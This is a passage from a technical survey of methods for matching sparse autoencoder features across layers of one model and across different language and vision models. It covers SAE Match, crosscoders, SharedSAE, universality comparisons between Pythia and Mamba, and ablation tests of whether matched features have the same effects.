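A feature "passes through" if its coefficients have a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of a feature in the next layer. It "disappears" if no feature in the next layer correlates that strongly with it, and "appears" if none in the previous layer does. One feature for the word "panic" passed through six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. Adding up the features in all layers' dictionaries would count such a feature six times. But at each layer, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared, and in the later layers the share reached 80%.

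The cut-off of 0.95 came from a person judging whether pairs of descriptions meant the same thing. It is strict, and the study has no same-layer control. Two SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds would also have many pairs below 0.95, even though the model does no computation between them, so some of the turnover must come from the SAEs.

Balcells and colleagues checked whether the next layer's SAE had simply missed the disappearing features. They measured how much of each feature's direction remained in that SAE's reconstruction error and found no sign of it. This makes an omission unlikely but doesn't show that the information is gone. The next SAE may represent the same direction with several other features, or the model may have moved the information to a new direction.

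Some new features looked like combinations of earlier ones. A layer-2 feature for Estonia fired almost only when two layer-1 features both fired, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. Balcells and colleagues compare this to an AND gate. Another feature, for the word "Life", fired almost every time either of two earlier features did, like an OR gate.

The scores establish only one of the two conditions that each gate requires. A necessity of 0.999 means that the Estonia feature rarely fires without its two predecessors. If both predecessors fired on 100 tokens and the Estonia feature fired on 10 of them, necessity would still be perfect, although a true AND gate would fire on all 100. Similarly, the scores do not rule out the "Life" feature firing on tokens where neither predecessor does. Other features became more specialised with depth. One in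 layer 2 responded to "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a related one in layer 4 responded mainly to evidence in court.

### One seed for all of Gemma Scope

The strongest objection to SAE Match is that every SAE in Google's Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, which Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team. They conclude that Balagansky and colleagues' positive results with SAE Match probably depend on the shared seed. Features with the same number in different layers would have started with the same direction, and training may not undo this.

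Two features that fire on the same text and have the same meaning are a good match, even if their SAEs were trained from the same seed. But a shared seed can inflate the fraction of features that have a match, because SAEs trained from different seeds might divide up the same activations differently. A shared seed could still be useful for tracing changes in the model, since it removes some of the variation between SAEs.

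Balagansky and colleagues' results limit the objection. As a baseline, they paired each feature with the one that has the same number in the next layer, and the squared distances were high. If most features had stayed close to a common starting direction, these distances would have been low. A minority could still have stayed close, which one could measure without any training by counting the matched pairs that have equal numbers. If the two orderings were unrelated, only about one matched pair in the whole dictionary would have equal numbers by chance.

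A full test needs at least two seeds per layer. Suppose SAEs with different seeds share 60% of their features within one layer and 50% between neighbouring layers, while SAEs with the same seed share 70% between neighbouring layers. Moving up a layer would lower the overlap by 10 points, and using the same seed would raise it by 20. Without the 60% within-layer figure, a cross-layer score of 50% would look like substantial change in the model, though 40 of the 50 missing points would come from training the SAEs with different seeds.

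Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to this test. They trained 21 SAEs with different seeds on each layer of GPT-2, then checked which features had a match in the next layer with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Stable features, which recur in nearly every run on their own layer, were far more likely to have a match than unstable features.

The paper doesn't specify whether the SAEs it compared across layers had different seeds, but the result counts against the objection either way. If the seeds differed, the matches can't come from a shared initialization. If the seeds were the same and initialization had a strong effect, the unstable features should also have had matches across layers, but few did. This evidence comes from TopK SAEs on GPT-2, so it doesn't show how much the seed contributed to the matches in Gemma Scope.

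### Tracing a feature to its source

SAE Match links features in one residual-stream SAE to features in the next, so it can't show which part of a layer produced a new feature. Laptev and colleagues add SAEs for the attention and MLP outputs. For each feature at the end of a layer, they compare its decoder vector with those of the features in the previous residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output, and find the highest cosine similarity for each of the three.

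| Previous residual stream | MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over |
| High | High | Processed by the layer |
| Low | High | New in this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained by cosine |

What counts as "high" varies by layer. Linking the steps gives a "flow graph" of the feature's history.

To check these labels, Laptev and colleagues ran four kinds of text through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which matched predecessors were active when a feature fired. The cosines differed between the resulting groups. Up to about layer 5, many features had no active predecessor. After layer 18, fewer features came from the MLP alone and more from the residual stream, so later layers seem to create fewer new features.

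This seems to contradict the 80% turnover that Balcells and colleagues found in the later layers of GPT-2, but the two studies use different models and measures. Laptev and colleagues only require the predecessor to be active on the same token, which is a much easier condition to meet than a correlation of 0.95. They also sample features as they fire, so frequent features count more, whereas Balcells and colleagues count every feature once. Both could be right if the later layers carry over their most frequently used features and replace many rare ones. Since Laptev and colleagues' main results use Gemma Scope, the shared seed may also have raised their residual-stream cosines.

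### Distant layers and optimal transport

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* measures the distance between two features using the activations on which they fire most strongly, as described in the section on matching. When the features come from different layers, the researchers take the activations for both features' tokens from a single layer, which avoids comparing directions across layers. Two features can be close even if they fire on entirely different tokens, and so have a Jaccard index of zero, as long as the model represents those tokens similarly.

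The paper compares this method with decoder cosine, as in feature flow, and with the squared distance of SAE Match. A language model described the features in 100 matched pairs and judged whether the two descriptions in each pair were similar. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged similar. The chained versions match features one layer at a time.

| Layers | Transport | Cosine | SAE Match | Cosine, chained | SAE Match, chained |
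|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68 | 66 | 56 | – | – |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23 | 20 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 59 | 20 | 17 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 34 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 35 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

With only 100 pairs, the small differences on GPT-2 mean little. The gap on Gemma is large even for neighbouring layers, probably because the SAEs there work on MLP outputs. The output of one MLP isn't part of the next one's output, so no direction carries over automatically. These SAEs are also from Gemma Scope and share a seed, but that evidently wasn't enough to give their features partners with similar meanings.

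Chained matches failed more often than direct ones between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, which is a problem for flow graphs that cover many layers. Laptev and colleagues chain their matches because they expect direct matching to fail over long distances.

The scoring somewhat favours optimal transport, because the language model wrote its descriptions from the features' activating tokens, and optimal transport uses those tokens too. When the researchers replaced features with their matches and measured the model's loss, the methods were almost tied. For layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the loss was 3.775 with transport, 3.774 with cosine and 3.776 with SAE Match. In a separate blind test within one Gemma layer, volunteers compared features for adding two digits and clearly preferred the transport matches.

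### One dictionary for several layers

Another approach is to apply one layer's SAE to the activations of other layers, as Bolik and colleagues did to find out whether lost features had been active earlier. The feature is the same by construction, so there are no features to match and no second SAE with a different random seed. But the SAE's thresholds suit the scale of activations in its own layer. Ignoring biases, a feature with a threshold of 10 and an encoder output of 12 would have an output of 6, and so be inactive, in an earlier layer where the activation had the same direction and half the length. Inactivity in another layer is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent. The method also can't find features that exist only in the other layer.

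Crosscoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learn a single dictionary for several layers at once. Each feature has one coefficient per token, computed from all the layers together, and a separate decoder direction for each layer:

$$z=\sigma\Big(\sum_\ell W_{enc}^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell)}+b_{enc}\Big),\qquad \hat h^{(\ell)}=W_{dec}^{(\ell)}z+b_{dec}^{(\ell)}$$

As *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* puts it, crosscoders "sidestep matching by tying the dictionaries". A feature's direction can change from layer to layer without the feature losing its identity, and a decoder column of length zero means that the feature is absent from that layer. (Crosscoders can also span two models.)

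A crosscoder's design partly assumes that layers share features, which is what matching is meant to test. A feature's coefficient on a token is the same in every layer, so a crosscoder can't directly represent a feature that grows stronger with depth on some tokens and weaker on others. If two features in different layers fire on nearly the same tokens, merging them frees a place in the dictionary, and their differences can end up in the reconstruction error. A feature that spans five layers therefore shows that one pattern of coefficients fits all five reasonably well. A crosscoder trained from another seed might combine the layers' features differently.

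### Carried forward or computed again

A match between layers doesn't show whether the model kept a feature or computed it again. Suppose the residual stream after layer 5 contains 4*d*. In one network, layer 6 adds nothing along *d*. In another, layer 6's MLP adds 3*d*, which it computes from other information in the stream. The later SAE has a feature with direction *d* in both cases, so the matches look the same.

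Removing 4*d* after layer 5 shows the difference. After layer 6, the first network has nothing left along *d*, while the second still has 3*d*, down from 7*d*. Whether the later feature stays active depends on its threshold, so it is better to measure the change in its coefficient. This test would miss the MLP's contribution if the MLP added 3*d* in response to the original 4*d*, because removing the original would remove both.

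| What the later layer does | Decoder cosine | Activation correlation | After removing the earlier direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the feature alone | High | High | The later feature disappears |
| Adds more of it from other information | High | High | The later feature weakens |
| Moves the concept to a new direction | Low | High | The later feature disappears |
| Uses the direction for another concept | High | Low | Little changes |

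Laptev and colleagues ran removals of this kind at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B. Removing the predecessor with the highest cosine switched off the later feature far more often than removing one picked at random from the top five. Removing a single predecessor had less effect when others were also active, as expected if the MLP or attention block supplies part of the feature. The "panic" feature in GPT-2 has correlations of 0.96 and above, which could fit any of the first three rows of the table. Decoder cosines could rule out the third row, but telling the first two apart would require an intervention.

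## Comparing features across models

Unlike the layers of one model, separately trained models do not share a residual stream. Researchers compare the models' features by when they fire or by how their directions are arranged, or they train one dictionary for several models. These methods test different versions of universality, the hypothesis that different models learn the same or corresponding features.

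### Four meanings of universality

| Claim | What would have to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical features | Both models contain the same basic concepts, one feature for each | A known list of true features, which exists only for artificial data |
| Corresponding features | A feature in one model fires on nearly the same text as a feature in the other | Activation correlation or firing-set overlap |
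| Feature spaces alike up to rotation | Features that are close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other | The angles or distances within each model |
| Similar circuits | Both models compute and use their features in the same way | Interventions |

None of the last three claims implies another. Suppose two models each have a Monday feature and a Tuesday feature, and each feature fires on the same tokens in both models. If the Monday and Tuesday directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in one model and 0 in the other, the features correspond but their arrangement differs. Conversely, three perpendicular directions for colours in one model can be rotated exactly onto three perpendicular directions for shapes in another, even though the matched features fire on different text.

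Chughtai and colleagues (2023) distinguish strong universality, where similarly trained models develop the same features and circuits, from weak universality, where they share only general principles and implement them differently. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) classify their results as weak universality. They claim that parts of the models' feature spaces have a similar structure, not that SAEs recover a true set of features.

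### Why decoder cosine fails

If we multiply a network's activation *h* by a rotation matrix *R* and rotate the weights of every layer to match, the network's outputs stay the same (setting aside normalisation steps that scale each coordinate separately). A feature with direction *d* now has direction *Rd*, and its coefficients are unchanged.

In two dimensions, a 90-degree rotation turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and gives every feature a cosine of 0 with its exact counterpart. A random rotation in 768 dimensions would reduce the cosines to the chance level, so matching features by decoder cosine would reveal almost no shared features in two networks that differ only by that rotation and behave identically.

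Nothing in training makes two models learn the same rotation of their activation space. Their activations may also differ in length. Pythia-70M has 512 numbers per token and Pythia-160M has 768, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Comparisons of geometry instead rely on the angles between directions within each model, which a rotation *R* doesn't change because *Rd₁* and *Rd₂* have the same cosine as *d₁* and *d₂*.

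Activation correlation avoids the problem of axes but requires activations from both models at the same positions in the text. Models from different families often split text differently, for example "1989" as one token or as "198" and "9". *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends an alignment method by Jiralerspong and Bricken from two models to four. Jiralerspong and Bricken used it to look for differences between language models from different families. The method extends a window in each model's token sequence until all the windows contain the same text, then compares the activations at their last tokens. With four tokenizers, 93% of the windows contained only one token per model.

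### From one-layer models to Mamba

Bricken and colleagues made the first such comparison of SAE features in 2023, using two one-layer transformers with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. They matched each feature in one model to the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. They had retrained both the transformer and the SAE, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the remaining disagreement.

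*Towards Universality* separates these causes and adds a change of architecture. It compares Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention heads. Both models learned from the same text and use the same tokenizer. The researchers trained SAEs with 24,576 features each on the residual stream after every layer (12 in Pythia, 24 in Mamba). They then used 1 million tokens to find each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any feature from any Mamba layer.

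| Pythia features compared with | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs with the width and sparsity of Mamba's | Below 0.2 |

Neurons did much worse, with an average of 0.291 between Pythia and Mamba, though random neurons scored only 0.078.

The correlation between Pythia and Mamba features is 0.319 below 1. Retraining the SAEs alone accounts for 0.194 of this gap, retraining the language model for another 0.081, and changing the architecture for the remaining 0.044. The last figure may be slightly too low, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gives twice as many candidates for each match.

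More than a quarter of Pythia features had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba feature. The features in these pairs were mostly simple, often firing on a single token, while features for broader themes tended to have lower correlations. A model with more simple features will therefore get a higher average correlation. This seems to explain why matching from Mamba to Pythia gave higher scores than the reverse, since simple features dominate more of Mamba's layers.

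To allow for complexity, the researchers subtracted each feature's correlation with the other Pythia model from its correlation with Mamba. The difference was under 0.05 for more than 60% of features, and they conclude that these features are shared across the two architectures. But a feature with a correlation of 0.15 in both comparisons also has a difference of zero, even though it has no real counterpart in either model. The share of features with high correlations in both comparisons would be better evidence.

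Matching features were also at similar relative depths in the two models. A feature in layer 3 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its best match around layer 6 of Mamba's 24. The results were similar, though slightly lower, for RWKV, another architecture without standard attention.

The same study tests the claim about circuits separately. If a text contains A followed by B and later A again, many language models predict B. In transformers, one attention head copies information about A to B's position, and another uses it to find B when A appears again. The researchers looked for the equivalent process in Mamba by replacing parts of its internal state with those from a run in which B was a different token. Replacing the state at layer 17 lowered B's score by 8 to 10 points, while replacing it at any other layer had an effect not much larger than 2 points.

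Mamba also joins the information about A and B before looking it up, but stores it at the token after B instead of at B. The algorithm is much the same but the implementation differs, which fits weak universality. High feature correlations could not have shown this, because they don't measure how a model computes its features.

### Geometry after filtering

Lan and colleagues test whether the feature spaces of different models are alike up to rotation. They pair each feature with its most correlated feature in the other model, order the decoder directions to match, and use two measures to compare how the two sets are arranged.

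Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of features within each model and correlates the two lists. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the linear combinations that correlate most strongly across the two sets, and averages those correlations. SVCCA is a looser measure than RSA because its linear combinations can stretch a space as well as rotate it.

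Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70 and the RSA score was 0.195. Pairing the same features at random gave scores of 0.009 and 0.0004. Middle layers were the most similar in most comparisons, while the first layers showed no significant similarity.

These scores describe only a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no shared word among their strongest tokens, and cases where several features have the same partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remain.

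The filters can change the result a lot. For two SAEs trained on the same small model from different seeds, removing features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, whereas removing features for randomly chosen tokens had no effect. Removing the pairs with repeated partners raised SVCCA between one layer of Pythia-70M and one of Pythia-160M from 0.03 to 0.35.

These filters have a reasonable basis, since two features that fire on exclamation marks may respond to quite different sentences, and pairing them could be a mistake. But removing pairs partly because they lower the score makes the score a poor estimate of how similar the whole feature spaces are.

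If 20% of features survive in each model, the distances between surviving features make up only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all distances. If these distances have a correlation of 0.7 across the two models and the rest have none, the correlation over the whole dictionaries is about 0.03, assuming both groups of distances have the same mean and spread.

The random pairings use the same selected features, so they don't correct for this, but they do show that selection can't explain the entire result. The pairing step doesn't use decoder directions, so if the two geometries were unrelated, pairing by correlation should do no better than pairing at random.

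Lan and colleagues also shuffled partners within a single subject, which is a stricter test. For 228 features about time in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.59 with the real partners and 0.05 with shuffled ones, so the two models arrange the features within this subject similarly. For 21 features about countries in two Gemma models, the scores were 0.39 and 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

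Another control compared Pythia-70M with a copy whose weights were random except for the token embeddings. Only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and both similarity scores were very low. But the SAEs in this test had relatively little training, and with such SAEs only 2% to 4% of pairs passed even when both networks were trained. The low similarity scores are therefore better evidence than the small number of pairs that passed.

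### The same-model ceiling

Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds share only some of their features. A comparison between two models also involves two SAEs, so we normally can't expect it to score higher than a comparison within one model.

Let *s* be the match rate between two SAEs on the same model and *u* the share of features whose concepts the other model also has. If a second SAE finds a concept with probability *s* whenever the model has it, and features without a counterpart never match, the match rate between the models is

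$$m=u\,s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{m}{s}$$

With *s* = 0.60 and *m* = 0.45, the models share an estimated *m*/*s* = 75% of the concepts, not 45%. If features without a counterpart match by chance at a rate *c*, the estimate becomes (*m* − *c*)/(*s* − *c*), which is 73% for *c* = 0.05.

This calculation assumes that features the models share are no easier for an SAE to find than other features, which is doubtful. As the section on seeds described, some features recur in nearly every run and others in hardly any. Suppose half of the features always recur and the other half recur 20% of the time, so that *s* is again 0.60. The same cross-model rate of 0.45 can then arise in several ways:

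| Shared, among features that always recur | Shared, among the rest | Cross-model match rate | Shared overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.45 | 45% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.45 | 65% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.45 | 85% |

The overall share could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, but for features that always recur, the range is only 70% to 90%. A comparison is therefore more informative when it uses several SAEs per model and includes only the features that recur within each model.

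Correlations also need to be compared with a random level and a ceiling. In *Towards Universality*, the random level is about 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.806. Mamba's correlation of 0.681 is about 80% of the way from the random level to the ceiling, and the other Pythia model's 0.725 is about 87% of the way.

Ognev and colleagues found a larger gap between four models of about a billion parameters from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). The median highest correlation was 0.45 between SAEs trained separately on different models, and 0.77 between two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model. The 0.77 ceiling comes from a single pair of runs on Qwen, so it may not apply to the other three models.

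These models differ in architecture, tokenizer and training data, whereas Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer and training data. Ognev and colleagues also searched for matches in only one layer of each model, while *Towards Universality* searched every layer. The larger gap therefore can't be attributed to architecture.

The ceiling also depends on how well the SAEs are trained. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs per layer of Pythia-70M on 100 million tokens, and the SVCCA between SAEs for the same layer averaged 0.376. For the small model mentioned above, SVCCA reached 0.94 after filtering. So a ceiling measured with one kind of SAE is of little use for interpreting scores from another.

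### Crosscoders and false differences

One way to avoid matching is to train a single dictionary for both models. The crosscoders of the previous section can do this, with a decoder column for each model instead of each layer. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to compare a base model with a fine-tuned version of it, such as a chat model. They look at the relative length of the two columns:

$$r=\frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|}{\|d^{\text{base}}\|+\|d^{\text{chat}}\|}$$

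A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 1 suggests a feature that only the chat model has.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) warn that the sparsity penalty can make shared features look unique to the chat model. The usual penalty multiplies each coefficient by the combined length of the feature's two columns, so lengthening a column increases the penalty even when the feature is already active.

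Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length *c* to the base model's. If the feature has a coefficient of 1 and columns of lengths *a* and *b* in the right directions, the loss is

$$(1-a)^2+(c-b)^2+\lambda(a+b)$$

The best lengths are *a* = 1 − λ/2 and *b* = *c* − λ/2, or *b* = 0 if *c* is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2, the chat column has a length of 0.8 and the base column has a length of 0. The relative length is then 1, although the base model has the concept too. The base model's share of the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error.

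The penalty can also fail to discourage two separate features for one shared concept. If the concept has a length of 1 in both models, a single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two features, one for each model, add 1 each, so the total is the same. The crosscoder could therefore represent the shared concept as one feature found only in the chat model and another found only in the base model.

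Minder and colleagues' remedy is a BatchTopK crosscoder, which selects features by their coefficient times the combined length of their two columns.

The loss then doesn't penalize a selected feature for the length of its columns. In the example, the base column gets its correct length of 0.2 and the relative length becomes 0.83, so the concept appears weaker in the base model but not absent from it. A shared feature also takes up only one of the *k* places, while two separate features would take up two.

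Comparing models on too little text can also produce false differences. Ognev and colleagues counted how many of their four models used each feature of a shared dictionary on at least 0.1% of tokens. Of the features that only one model seemed to use in a sample of 20,000 tokens, 22% were still used by only one model in a sample of 100,000. Another 36% were used by more than one, and the rest fell below the usage threshold in every model. Features used by all four models were far more stable, with 92% still used by all four in the larger sample.

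### What joint training imposes

A crosscoder needs every model's activations to compute its coefficients, so it works poorly when only one model is available. Universal SAEs, which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced for vision models in 2025, compute the coefficients from one model's activations. Each training batch uses the encoder of a randomly chosen model, and every decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations from the resulting coefficients.

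Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE has a separate encoder and decoder for each of four language models, which share one list of 32,768 features. During training, it scales each model's coefficients to a common length, adds them up and keeps the 128 features with the largest totals, so all four models have the same active features. Half of the time, the selection is based on only one randomly chosen model's coefficients. Each model's coefficients must also reconstruct the activations of the other three, after an adjustment for scale.

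When each model selected its own features, SharedSAE reconstructed slightly less accurately than separate SAEs, with an average explained variance of 0.803 compared with 0.831. On average, all four models selected 59 of the same 128 features for a given piece of text, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The median correlation between models was 0.785, slightly above the 0.77 between two separate SAEs on the same Qwen model.

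Scoring above the ceiling doesn't mean that different models agree more than a model agrees with itself. The ceiling applies to SAEs trained separately, whereas here training rewards agreement directly. Ognev and colleagues measured the effect of this reward in an earlier, smaller version of the experiment by removing the requirement to reconstruct the other models:

| Measure | With the requirement | Without it |
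|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, relative to separate SAEs | 0.945 | 0.943 |
| Explained variance of other models' activations | 0.602 | 0.042 |
| Median correlation between models | 0.874 | 0.698 |
| Overlap among each feature's 50 strongest tokens, all four models | 20 | 10 |

Agreement fell sharply, but each model's own reconstruction hardly changed. So at least two dictionaries describe the models about equally well, and joint training picks the one in which the models agree more. A successful shared dictionary shows that a common description exists, but not that separate training would find it or that it is the right one for either model.

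Comparing how the decoder directions are arranged is a more independent check, because SharedSAE doesn't directly train the angles between features to agree. For features that all four models use, RSA between the models was 0.31 and SVCCA was 0.34, compared with 0 and 0.17 for shuffled pairs. The spaces therefore share some geometry, but much less than one might expect from the agreement in firing.

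### Models left out of training

A stronger test is to freeze the shared dictionary and add a model that was not used to train it. Ognev and colleagues did this with each of their four models in turn, training only the new model's encoder, decoder and biases. On average, the added model reached 98% of the explained variance of its own separate SAE, and its features correlated with those of the other models as strongly as under joint training.

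They also added Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks replace standard attention with linear attention, which needs less compute. On this model, the dictionary explained 97% as much variance as the model's separate SAE, so it is not limited to the architecture that produced it.

This success depended on how the new encoder was trained. When training used only features selected by the original models, explained variance for Qwen3.5 was just 0.349 with its own encoder selecting the features. It rose to 0.779 when that encoder selected the features half of the time during training. Showing that a model can be described with features selected by other models is therefore a weaker result than showing that its own encoder selects suitable ones.

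Even here, training pushes the new model towards agreement, because its encoder learns from the features that the original models select and its decoder can assign any direction to each feature. The test does establish that firing patterns learned without the new model can describe its activations well. Adding a network with random weights in the same way would show how much of this fit comes from the text alone.

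*One Adapter Pair per Model* maps activations into a common space before they reach the SAE. Each language model has one linear adapter into this 3,072-dimensional space and another back out. The adapters are trained to reconstruct activations, and also to bring different models' vectors for the same text together and push vectors for different texts apart. A single TopK SAE with *k* = 32 is then trained on the vectors from four models (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3), without labels showing which model each vector came from.

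For the same text, the active sets of any two of these models had an average Jaccard index between 0.59 and 0.61. An index of 0.60 means that the two sets share about 24 of their 32 features. OLMo 2 7B was added after the common space was fixed and was not used to train the SAE, yet its index with the other models was between 0.60 and 0.61.

The SAE had not been trained on OLMo, but OLMo's adapter had learned to place each text near the average position of the other four models. The SAE is the same function for every model, so it should activate similar features for nearby vectors. The overlap therefore mainly measures how well the adapters align the models, and provides little evidence about which features SAEs trained separately on each model would find.

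The random level of about 0.001 is also too low a baseline, for the reasons given in the section on overlap between inputs. A fairer baseline would compare one model's active set on a text with another model's active set on an unrelated text.

This study included only models that passed a compatibility test. The researchers fitted a linear map between each candidate's activations and Llama's, then used it to pick out the matching text from 4,096 options. This worked at least 98% of the time for four of the nine candidates, which stayed in the study. It worked less than 5% of the time for the other five, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, so they were left out.

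A failed linear map doesn't prove that a model has different features. Ognev and colleagues included a smaller Gemma 3 model in their shared dictionary with good results, although its size, layer and alignment method differed. But an overlap of 0.60 among models that passed a linear-map test can't serve as an estimate for language models in general.

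## Whether matched features have the same effects

A researcher who removes a feature to change a model's output may want to know whether removing the matching feature in another SAE would have the same effect. Decoder cosine similarity isn't enough to determine this, because it compares the directions two features add to the activations but not when the features fire. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that similarity in direction and similarity in firing can vary independently, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly.

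Suppose the activation is 2*d* on every French and every German token. Two SAEs could each have one feature for French and one for German, all four with the direction *d*. The French feature of one SAE has a cosine of 1 with the German feature of the other, but the two never fire together. Conversely, if every activation is a multiple of (1, 1), features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) always fire together at equal strength, but their cosine is 0. Bal (2026) likewise warns in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* that, on artificial data with known features, a learned direction can be right even when the encoder behaves differently from the true feature.

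In an extreme case, Li copied vision SAEs and reassigned the encoder rows. Every matched pair had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs had similar effects. In copies that Li only reordered and rescaled, all 640 pairs had similar effects.

Comparing the encoder rows as well would expose a shuffled copy. Paulo and Belrose require the encoder and decoder cosines to both exceed 0.7, because this excludes over 99% of the features for which the two matchings disagree. But many pairs that meet this requirement have different effects.

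### Removing a feature and its match

Li tested this on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which split an image into patches and carry one vector per patch from layer to layer. In each setting, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on 4,000 images and sampled 128 features from each SAE. Li then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair every sampled feature with one feature in each of the other four SAEs, which gives 2,560 pairs.

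For each pair, Li removed the first feature from every vector at the SAE's layer and recorded the change δ in the encoder's final output. Removing the matched feature instead gave a second change, δ′. The output error compares the two:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

The sums run over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect. Identical effects score 0, and a match whose removal changes nothing scores 1. Two effects of equal size need a cosine of at least 0.875 to pass. The order of the features also matters. A match with half the effect in the same direction scores 0.25 and passes, but if the two features are swapped, the match has twice the effect, so it scores 1 and fails.

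In the table, a strong match is a pair of features whose decoder and encoder cosines both exceed 0.7. Li developed the test in the first setting, and each of the other settings differs from the first in one way.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Strong matches | Strong matches that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 1,301 | 266 |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 512 | 208 |
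| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 1,338 | 281 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 3,072 | 70% | 2,016 | 226 |

Outside the development setting, every match that passed was strong, but 11% to 41% of strong matches failed. A match rate based on both cosines would therefore overstate how many edits carry over, most of all at layer 6. The share that passed fell when Li moved to an earlier layer and rose when Li halved the dictionary's width, while changing the encoder made little difference. Sparsity also varied with these choices. The layer 6 SAEs had 552 features active per patch and the half-width SAEs had only 76, so sparsity could explain part of the gap.

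Almost no pairs passed in the controls. When the second SAE had random decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. With SAEs trained on Gaussian noise, which Li ran on layer 11 only, one pair of 2,560 passed at half width and none elsewhere. When the matches were reassigned among trained features, none of 4,608 pairs passed. These controls show that the test does not pass nearly every pair, but they are weak because a random direction or a randomly chosen feature has little in common with the original. The second-closest feature in the other SAE would be a harder comparison.

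The passes are also concentrated in certain features. At layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled features passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If every feature had the same 12% chance of passing with each SAE, fewer than one would have done so. The corresponding counts were 211 for SigLIP and 368 for the half-width SAEs.

Li chose the bound of 0.25. A bound of 0.1 would lower the share at layer 6 from 12% to 7.5%, and a bound of 0.5 would raise it to 16%. For the half-width SAEs, the same bounds give 61% and 75%, so the gap between the settings doesn't depend on the choice of bound. Li tested only vision encoders with small ReLU SAEs, so it is unknown whether the shares apply to language models. Passing also doesn't show that an effect is large, since the weakest effect Li accepted at layer 6 could be as small as about 0.1% of the size of the encoder's output.

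### A cheaper test at the edited layer

The output test has to run the later layers for every feature. Li also compared what the two features subtract at the layer itself, which needs no later layers. On one patch, let the coefficients be *z* and *z′* and the unit directions *d* and *d′*, with cosine *c*. The squared difference between the two contributions is

$$\|z'd'-z\,d\|^2=z^2+z'^2-2c\,zz'$$

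Adding this up over all patches and dividing by the sum of *z*² gives the layer error:

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{\sum z'^2}{\sum z^2}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sum zz'}{\sqrt{\sum z^2\sum z'^2}}$$

The error depends on three quantities. The decoder cosine *c* measures how similar the two features' directions are, ρ measures how far the features fire on the same patches in the same proportions, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error is small only when all three are close to 1.

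Suppose the two features each fire with a coefficient of 1 on five patches, three of them shared. Then *r* = 1 and ρ = 3/5 = 0.6. With *c* = 0.95, the layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.86, more than three times the bound. Most of this error comes from the four patches where only one feature fires, which add 4 to the sum of squared differences. The slight difference in direction adds only 0.3 across the three shared patches.

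Changing the match's strength can't bring this pair's error within the 0.25 bound. For given *c* and ρ, the error is smallest at *r* = *c*ρ, where it equals 1 − (*c*ρ)², or 0.68 in the example. A pair can meet the bound only if *c*ρ is at least 0.87. With the usual match threshold of *c* = 0.7, the lowest possible layer error is 0.51, even for two features that always fire together. This helps explain why so many strong matches fail.

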